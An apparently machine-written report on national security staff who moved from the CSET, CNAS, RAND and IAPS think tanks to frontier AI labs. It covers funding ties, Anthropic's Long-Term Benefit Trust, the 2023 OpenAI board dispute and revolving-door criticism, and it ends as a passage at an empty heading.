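# National security staff from CSET, CNAS, RAND and IAPS who moved to frontier AI labs

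## The four think tanks, the labs and what counts as a move

Since the early 2020s, a number of people who worked on national security at American think tanks have taken jobs at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This report covers staff from four think tanks: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the RAND Corporation, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

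Some of the people who moved write a lab's policy positions or deal with its government customers, and a few help oversee a lab without working for it. Most of those whose moves are documented held a US government job between the think tank and the lab. That is why the moves come up in arguments about the revolving door, the movement of people between government or policy bodies and the companies affected by their work. People disagree about whether the moves mainly inform the labs or mainly compromise the think tanks and the government.

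### The think tanks

CSET opened in 2019 inside Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it Washington's first think tank focused entirely on security and emerging technology. Its researchers study AI chips, cyber operations, biotechnology and above all China. In 2025 they examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to see which Chinese companies supply the country's military. Helen Toner, who helped found the center, says in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice* that it has 50 staff. Toner became interim executive director in September 2025, and by July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

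CNAS was founded in 2007, and Richard Fontaine is its chief executive. It covers defence and foreign policy broadly, and AI is one of its several programmes. CNAS (2025) describes a multiyear AI Security and Stability Initiative, which has produced reports on chip smuggling to China, computing partnerships abroad, AI-enabled cyber weapons and autonomous military systems.

RAND is by far the oldest and largest of the four. It has been an independent nonprofit since 1948 and is funded mainly by government research contracts. Matheny now runs it. Its AI work is done in a division for global and emerging risks, which, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President* (2026), includes a Center for AI, Security, and Technology, a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, and a China center.

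IAPS is the smallest of the four think tanks. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator site, lists a founding date of 2024 and a staff of 11 to 20 in December 2025 on its page *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Legally, IAPS operates under Rethink Priorities, a California nonprofit, and answers to its board. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes a programme that covers AI from today's models to possible superintelligence, including work on foreign customers' remote access to advanced American computing power.

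### Who pays for them

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded all four think tanks. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The figures below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, except for the latest RAND gift, which comes from the aggregator Longterm Wiki's entry *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

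| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk | Open Philanthropy |
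| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | AI and security projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI governance, over three years | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8,324,325 | AI governance, over three years | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Several initiatives, including a China center | Good Ventures |
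| RAND | 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Probably July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Several initiatives | Good Ventures |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10,000,000 | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |
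| IAPS | January 2024 | $2,916,898 | Salaries and running costs | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and running costs | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support, over two years | Good Ventures |

That comes to about $102 million for CSET, $42 million for RAND, $15 million for IAPS and $14 million for CNAS, and there may be grants missing. (The Washington Examiner gives $97 million for CSET between 2019 and 2021. The grant pages add up to slightly more, and CSET itself spoke of more than $100 million.)

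How much each think tank depended on the money matters more than the totals. The Examiner describes CSET in those years as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy. The 2025 grant to IAPS works out at nearly $6 million a year for at most 20 or so people, which probably covers most of the budget. RAND could carry on without its gifts. Unusually, though, Open Philanthropy gave most or all of them to be spent at Matheny's discretion, so its relationship was as much with him as with RAND.

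One goal of CSET's launch grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, was to "train and prepare staff, students, faculty, and affiliates" for key policy roles. From the start, the plan included people leaving CSET for influential jobs elsewhere, though in government rather than at AI companies.

The connection to Anthropic is through Moskovitz, a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The $55 million that launched CSET came two years earlier, so a stake in Anthropic can't explain it. The August 2021 grant to CSET, and everything in the table for RAND and IAPS, came after the investment. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit personally from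 those shares, but the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Critics of the think tanks have emphasized this link.

CSET receives money from a frontier lab, if one counts a lab's parent company. Its list of 2025 donors puts Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, in the top bracket of $1 million or more, and Google owns Google DeepMind. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and the chip maker NVIDIA gave less than $15,000. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Open Philanthropy is also absent, but the list covers gifts made in 2025, and CSET had expected Open Philanthropy's 2021 money to last through that year.

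IAPS rules out such gifts because it accepts nothing from for-profit organisations. It describes its funders as non-profit philanthropies and individual donors only. Longterm Wiki also lists "allied governments", but IAPS's own account is more reliable. It is unclear whether CNAS or RAND has received such gifts, because the grant pages cover only one funder.

### Why the labs wanted security people

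In 2019 a company building language models had little obvious use for an expert on the Chinese military. That changed for several reasons, one of which was that the US government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, giving the labs a direct interest in how officials wrote the rules. Shortly after Donald Trump took office in 2025, Anthropic wrote to the administration urging it to keep the controls on national security grounds. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so it has a commercial interest in them too. Someone who has studied the chip supply chain at a think tank, or helped write the rules in government, is useful to a lab for both its security and its commercial aims.

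CSET's *Helen Toner* refers to Pentagon agreements with seven major technology companies to put AI into classified military systems. Selling to defence customers takes people who hold security clearances, know how the Pentagon buys things, and can tell engineers what an officer would do with a model.

The remaining reason is misuse, which is perhaps the one closest to think-tank research. Labs test whether their models would help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and judging the results takes knowledge of how real attackers work. Misuse in cyberattacks has already happened. CSET's annual report mentions Chinese hackers' use of Anthropic's tools in the first reported hacking campaign orchestrated by AI. On biological threats, CSET already had a team briefing national security agencies. The labs were short of people with this kind of expertise, whom the think tanks had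 spent years recruiting.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Besides hiring, one lab gave outsiders a role in choosing its board. Two think-tank chiefs have held that role, first Matheny, while he was running RAND, and later Fontaine of CNAS.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this insufficient because only shareholders, not the public, can elect, remove or sue the directors. So in 2023 the company created the Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust holds a class of stock, Class T, that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

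The Trust's share of the board grew in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority.

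The Trust appointees' majority was short-lived. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that one of the four resigned in May and that the Trust had not filled the seat by October. That left three Trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), and the Trust kept its right to appoint a majority of the board. Two features of the new structure counterbalance the Trust's power. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, which lets them choose the other three directors. The board's nominating committee can also refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat among the Trust's four and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's staff, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026),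 a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, including Matheny. Trustees serve one-year terms and advise the company's leadership. Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026. The vacancy arose in August, when a trustee left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee can therefore go from having no financial stake in the company to holding a senior job there within a month.

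It is less clear what the trustees can do beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block important decisions. Anthropic says only that the Trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. As loops reads the company's charter, these actions include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and the Trust could stop them only through the directors it appoints. This narrower reading seems better supported. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but outsiders could not check what size is required because the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026.

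A trustee has little say over any particular product or contract but quite a lot over who sits on the board. The role is awkward for the head of a think tank because of divided duties rather than money. They have a duty to one AI company's mission while running an organisation that advises the government on all of them.

### What counts as a move

A move is direct if the person holds no other job between the think tank and the lab, as when an analyst leaves RAND and goes straight to OpenAI. It is indirect if they work elsewhere in between, for example by spending two years on the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates US foreign and security policy. Someone who holds posts at a think tank and a lab at the same time has a dual affiliation. Examples include an adjunct fellow at CNAS whose main job is at a lab, and the head of a think tank who serves as an Anthropic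 trustee.

The distinctions matter because the possible conflicts differ. In a direct move, the possible conflict concerns research the person published while looking for the next job. In an indirect move, it concerns decisions the person made in government, where ethics rules apply and the stakes are higher. A dual affiliation is a possible conflict whatever the person did in the past, because they hold both interests at the same time. Readers of a policy paper can reasonably expect to be told about both.

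Lab posts differ as well, and the word "joined" covers too many of them.

- Policy staff write the company's positions and argue for them before legislators and officials.
- Staff in public-sector sales and partnerships win government contracts and look after the customers, which makes their old contacts commercially valuable in the plainest sense.
- Paid advisers sell part of their time, often while keeping a main job elsewhere.
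- Trustees and directors oversee the company or choose those who do, and their task is at least partly to restrain it.

This report names a person only if a public professional source, such as an employer's page, an official biography or a published announcement, documents both the think-tank post and the lab post. A shared funder or a name's disappearance from a staff list is not enough.

This test favours senior people. Labs announce the appointment of trustees and directors, but rarely of analysts. Think tanks publicise arrivals more readily than departures. CNAS named a new research associate and a new research assistant in its December 2025 announcement, but think tanks seldom announce when such staff leave. CSET's staff page lists only current staff, and its one-line entries for non-resident fellows mostly omit their other employers. Aggregator sites fill some of the gaps, but the confusion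 over IAPS's funders suggests they are better for finding leads than for confirming facts.

Nobody can therefore work out from these sources what share of a think tank's staff ends up at the labs. The problem is worst for IAPS, where most staff could be junior and two or three people leaving unannounced would be a sizeable share of the organisation.

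## 2019 to 2024: from think tanks into government, and the first ties to labs

The well-documented moves out of the four think tanks in these years were from CSET to the White House, after Joe Biden took office in January 2021. Most links with the labs were roles people held alongside a think-tank job, such as a board seat.

### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. He oversaw policy on technology and national security at the NSC and the White House science office. He then became chief executive of RAND.

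Tarun Chhabra, who had been a senior fellow at CSET, coordinated technology policy at the NSC from 2021 to 2025. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, a short biography, credits him with leading the development of US policy on export and investment controls, and with the diplomacy needed to win allies' support. He had earlier been a director of strategic planning at the NSC and a speechwriter for a defense secretary. He worked at CSET between government jobs, as people have long done at Washington think tanks.

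Ben Buchanan directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. Matheny brought him into the White House to help write AI policy, and the news site Semafor later called him one of the "key architects" of the limits on chip exports to China. Chhabra and Buchanan both went on to work for Anthropic. But Anthropic was a new company raising its first money in early 2021, so a White House job then seems unlikely to have been a step towards working there.

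### Who paid Buchanan

Buchanan kept his Georgetown job when Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits. The borrowed person takes leave to work for the agency but usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the two sides agree on who bears the cost. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month, according to documents the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

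The reimbursement meant that taxpayers paid for the White House adviser. If Georgetown had borne the cost itself, a private donor might in effect have been paying, because almost all of CSET's money then came from Open Philanthropy.

A case closer to donors paying government staff had already caused controversy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

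Buchanan's case still raises a smaller worry, because an official on leave has a reason not to upset the people who fund the job he can go back to. Nothing the Examiner reported suggests that this affected his advice, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

### Think-tank and lab posts at the same time

At least five people held a post at one of the think tanks and a post at a lab together.

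| Person | Think-tank post | Lab post | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | CSET, director of strategy | OpenAI, board director | September 2021 to November 2023 |
| Tasha McCauley | RAND, adjunct senior management scientist | OpenAI, board director | Until November 2023, start unclear |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, chief executive | Anthropic, trustee | September to December 2023 |
| Jack Clark | CSET, non-resident fellow | Anthropic, co-founder | Dates unclear |
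| Michael Sellitto | CNAS, adjunct fellow | Anthropic, head of geopolitics and security | Dates unclear |

Clark and Sellitto worked at labs and had secondary affiliations with think tanks. An adjunct or non-resident fellowship is usually a light commitment, but it lets a company's employee speak and publish under an independent organization's name. It is also easy to miss. SCAI's *Michael Sellitto*, a biography on a Singapore government site, mentions his work on the NSC staff (2015 to 2018) and as founding deputy director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, but not his CNAS affiliation.

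CSET also worked with a lab without anyone changing jobs. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report led by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, describes steps labs could take to reduce the risk of conflict. Two CSET researchers, Konaev and Lohn, helped write it.

Matheny's tie was the most senior of these and one of the shortest. Anthropic named him to the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, after a year-long search. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said the seat had gone through a conflict-of-interest review and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". He stepped down in December. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, was that he wanted to preempt any potential conflict with RAND's policy work.

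That reason is sensible, but it applied equally in September, because RAND was advising the government on AI throughout. Also in December, Politico reported on RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the story, and it is unclear which came first.

### Helen Toner and the OpenAI board

Toner owed her board seat partly to CSET. OpenAI (2021) cited her post there and her expertise in AI policy when it announced her appointment on 8 September 2021. She had also worked at Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky had invited her to take his place on the board. A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI, and its directors answered to the organisation's mission rather than to investors.

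In October 2023 CSET published "Decoding Intentions", a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. It asks how a government or company can make its promises about AI believable. The authors' answer is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. CSET sets out four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test models.
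- Sunk costs come at the start, as when a government builds test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing checks on how a data centre uses its chips.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can earn them back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

Two of the three case studies are about governments. The third is about companies releasing language models, and it caused the trouble. The authors contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. By waiting, they wrote, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". (The wording comes from an Ars Technica article reposted by CCStartup.)

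A sitting OpenAI director had put her name to a paper that praised OpenAI's main rival and compared OpenAI unfavorably with it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reprimanded her. According to Futurism, citing the New York Times, he complained in an email that the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach.

Toner reportedly apologised to the board. Altman then tried to get her removed by playing the directors off against one another, according to New Yorker reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. That account first rested on a single unnamed source but now has named ones. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, including in his campaign against her. McCauley testified about the campaign in court in May 2026.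 *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

On 17 November 2023, four directors, including Toner and McCauley, dismissed Altman. The board's public reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned on 22 November, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she regarded as intimidation (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

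The paper probably did not cause the firing. The best evidence is testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that the process began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with concerns. She blamed a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). For example, directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, and therefore since well before October 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The paper seems to have mattered because Altman's response to it gave the other directors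 a new example of the behavior they already complained about.

These witnesses all took part in the firing and have good reason to present it as carefully considered. A law firm's inquiry concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn to profit-making, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right in November 2023.

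Altman had some grounds for objecting to the paper, since directors of ordinary companies don't publish work that ranks a competitor higher while a regulator is investigating. But OpenAI had recruited Toner for her policy research, and a director of a nonprofit with a safety mission could reasonably think that candour about safety was part of the job. CSET also owed its readers an honest comparison of the labs. It is difficult to think of a wording that would have met all these expectations, but Toner could have stayed off the paper or left the company case study to her co-authors.

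In this case CSET criticized the lab, whereas people who worry about dual affiliations usually expect the think tank to go easy on it. This is weak evidence of CSET's independence, because outsiders can't count the papers that a researcher with a board seat decides not to write.

The affair also drew CSET into a corporate fight. Its then director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios that the authors had been "primarily looking at government entities". He also pointed out that Altman had often reassured officials by saying his board could fire him, which is a costly signal in the paper's sense. The board did fire him but couldn't keep him out. Murdick thought that people who want to get products out quickly "definitely have an edge now".

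### Horizon fellows in Congress

The first sustained criticism of the think tanks' ties came in October 2023, while Toner was still on the board, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The nonprofit, which Open Philanthropy had helped start in 2022, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. The 1970 personnel act allowed this too, though unlike in Buchanan's case, the nonprofit paid.

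Much of this was on Horizon's website. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow handling AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, sat on Anthropic's four-person board.

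Critics quoted by Politico said the big labs could gain from licensing. If companies needed a government licence to build advanced AI, the big labs could get one and smaller rivals might not. The article's best document on licensing is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House. Alstott sent a licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

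The email shows a RAND researcher privately pressing a policy on Congress, but it doesn't show that a lab wanted him to. The labs also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Altman had called for it, while Anthropic's Clark had come out against it that June because it "looks like picking winners". The theory therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, although Anthropic had closer ties to Open Philanthropy.

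Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme didn't pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or steer them to particular offices. The claim about screening is somewhat doubtful, because Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided" and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest labs most. Dustin Moskovitz pledged to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

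In response, CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, CNAS said it takes no institutional positions, and RAND cited its rules against influence by funders. Aides to Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich, another of the senators, said their bosses made their own decisions.

### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4. Politico based this on an AI researcher's account and a recording, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*.

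RAND did not deny helping with Biden's executive order, so the dispute was about how much it helped. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday described initial recommendations for some provisions and defended sharing research with policymakers as part of RAND's purpose. Liberty Nation quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had turned into an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping the White House carry out its own priorities. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, mentions a wave of concern among some of RAND's own staff.

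Helping to draft government policy is fairly normal for RAND, but the timing was less normal. In the weeks before Biden signed an order that would regulate Anthropic, Matheny's staff were helping to write it while he was an Anthropic trustee. There is no evidence that Anthropic had any say in the drafts, though an outsider had no easy way to check.

In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order. He wrote that it contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023, which is probably his best evidence of RAND's influence, since anyone can compare the two texts. Cruz was careless elsewhere in the letter, describing Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after he had left and calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies,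 when its money comes mostly from Moskovitz.

### CSET and the chip controls

Critics on the left and the right criticised CSET over the October 2022 chip export controls. In February 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement with which Open Philanthropy is closely aligned. Jacobin's evidence was that senior officials had written in favour of such controls while they were CSET members or alumni.

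Former CSET staff had influence, as Chhabra's own biography shows, but what they wrote beforehand is not evidence that CSET was directing them. An administration that wanted to be tough on Chinese technology would naturally hire people who had argued for that. CSET's general answer is the one Murdick had given Axios a few months earlier, that its researchers "don't have an ideology" when they start a piece of work.

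The Examiner's documents, which came out in April 2026, show how Matheny hired Buchanan, what Buchanan was to work on and who paid him. The Examiner linked this to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who had put money into both Anthropic and CSET's main funder, and through Anthropic's support for the export controls. These facts are true, but the Anthropic letter it cites dates from 2025, more than two years after the first controls, and supporting an existing policy doesn't show that Anthropic ordered it. The Examiner also conceded that ties to CSET do not mean donors were dictating anyone's views.

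It also made a more modest complaint that is harder to dismiss. Donors tend to back people who already agree with them, so more of those people end up in government than otherwise would, without anyone having to give an instruction.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the personnel act to hire AI experts. The Examiner also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

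## 2025 and 2026: who joined Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs

Biden's technology officials left the White House in January 2025. By the end of May, two of them who had earlier worked at CSET were at Anthropic, one as an employee and one as an adviser. In June, the chief executive of CNAS became an Anthropic trustee. These three are most of the publicly documented cases from 2025 and 2026. A search covering all four think tanks found nobody who had moved directly from one of them to a lab.

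### Two former White House officials at Anthropic

Tarun Chhabra, the former CSET senior fellow who coordinated technology policy at the NSC, is Anthropic's head of national security policy. His exact start date is unclear, but *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) listed him among the company's hires on 30 May 2025. He therefore joined Anthropic at most a little over four months after leaving government, and about four years after leaving CSET.

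In a summer 2026 podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra said the job involves both preparing officials and members of Congress for what is coming in AI and getting the best technology to the US government and its closest allies.

He also still argues for the chip export controls he worked on in government. On the podcast he said that someone who steals the methods for building a model still needs the computing power to use them. He estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought the lead could be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies stopped training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. He thought China might well be ahead already if there were no export controls.

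Anthropic wants this too, but it probably hired someone who already agreed with the company, since he had led the work on export controls before he joined. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which the Washington Examiner obtained in advance (*Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*), he argued that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep America's lead, so he is not simply defending his own record.

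Chhabra is also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank that is not one of the four. The heading of his official witness biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*, gives only that title. The first sentence of the text mentions Anthropic, but someone skimming a list of witnesses could take him for an independent scholar.

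Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI before going to the White House, works mainly as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University and also advises Anthropic. Albergotti described him in May 2025 as an adviser working on "safety and other issues". He was still a consultant in July 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on a public statement about building the means to slow AI development. How much time he gives Anthropic and what it pays him are not public.

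Albergotti credited Buchanan with a leading part in the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that limited chip exports to Gulf states and other countries. The Trump administration dropped the Gulf policy and agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. One person familiar with the matter said Buchanan opposed the deal while he was advising Anthropic.

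Buchanan, a former official, was thus defending his own rule while working for Anthropic, which had a stake in the outcome. But he seems to have gone further than the company did in public. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke that month about both the benefits of building data centres abroad on American chips and the need to examine their security closely. This suggests that Buchanan was giving his own view, though the evidence is one anonymous source and one set of conference remarks.

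Buchanan signed the July statement as a consultant to Anthropic, but his link to the company is easy to miss. His short biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Ben Buchanan*, mentions Johns Hopkins, the White House and his three books but not Anthropic. The same page advertises a talk he gave in January 2026 that was partly about the role of frontier labs.

### Fontaine joins the trust

Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025, according to *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*, a copy of a TechCrunch story. He remained chief executive of CNAS, so this is a dual affiliation rather than a move. In its announcement, Anthropic cited his experience at the NSC, in the State Department, in Congress and on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

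By August 2025 Fontaine had a second role at Anthropic, on a panel of national security and public-sector advisers. The other members include a former deputy director of the CIA, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*.

Fontaine's roles as trustee and panel member don't fit together especially well. He helps choose directors who are supposed to supervise Anthropic's management, and he also advises the company on the kind of work those directors supervise. Even acting in good faith, he would have to keep track of which role he is in whenever Anthropic discusses a military customer.

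### The cases side by side

The one earlier case from RAND didn't involve a government job. Marina Favaro was an analyst at RAND Europe, then worked on emerging technology and arms control at other research bodies, including King's College London, before joining Anthropic as a policy analyst in January 2023. This career history comes from The Org's *Marina Favaro*, a staff directory entry, which is weaker evidence than an employer's biography. The July 2026 signature list confirms only that she was still at Anthropic, by then in the Anthropic Institute, its research group on AI's effects on society.

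| Person | Think tank and years | Job between | Lab | Post | Start | Still in post in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET, some time between 2019 and 2021 | NSC, 2021 to 2025 | Anthropic | Head of national security policy | By 30 May 2025 | Probably; last confirmed summer 2026 |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET, until 2021 | White House, 2021 to 2025 | Anthropic | Consultant, alongside a professorship | By 30 May 2025 | Probably; last confirmed July 2026 |
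| Richard Fontaine | CNAS, current chief executive | None; holds both posts | Anthropic | Trustee and member of an advisory panel | June 2025 (trust), August 2025 (panel) | Unclear; last confirmed August 2025 |
| Marina Favaro | RAND Europe, years unclear | Several research institutes | Anthropic | Policy analyst, later at the Anthropic Institute | January 2023 | Probably; last confirmed July 2026 |

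Fontaine's one-year term as a trustee would have come up for renewal in mid-2026.

A second CNAS case is possible but unconfirmed. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, identifies a former NSC staff member at Anthropic who has the same name as a former CNAS associate fellow. The fellow studied China, North Korea and American alliances in Asia, which would be good preparation for the NSC. But the CNAS biography doesn't mention the NSC or Anthropic, and the Revolving Door Project gives no job title. They may well be the same person, but a shared name is not enough to count the case.

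### OpenAI, the other labs and IAPS

Everyone in the table went to Anthropic. Anthropic may recruit more from these think tanks than other labs do, which would fit its early ties to people and funders around CSET and RAND. Or its hires may attract more attention because it has been in open conflict with the Trump administration.

OpenAI hires people with similar government experience. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, was a senior Pentagon official and directed strategic planning on Biden's NSC staff. The Revolving Door Project names three others at OpenAI, who came from the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's chip programme. These short descriptions don't include any post at CSET, CNAS, RAND or IAPS, but they could easily leave out a few years as an analyst.

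The search found no documented moves to Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, though there may have been moves that weren't documented.

IAPS is the think tank where one would most expect people to leave for the labs, because one of its programmes exists to start careers in AI policy. The programme gives fellows access to a professional network and, in select cases, money to help them change careers. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, former fellows have taken full-time jobs in "industry", government and think tanks. The page names seven nonprofits or research bodies, including RAND and IAPS itself, but names no companies under "industry".

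An older IAPS page on its 2024 fellows gives some individual plans. One fellow was going to the AI Futures Project, which is not a lab but a nonprofit started by a former OpenAI researcher. Some IAPS fellows have probably joined labs, since "industry" is vague enough to include lab jobs, but there is no documented case.

### What the labs advertise for

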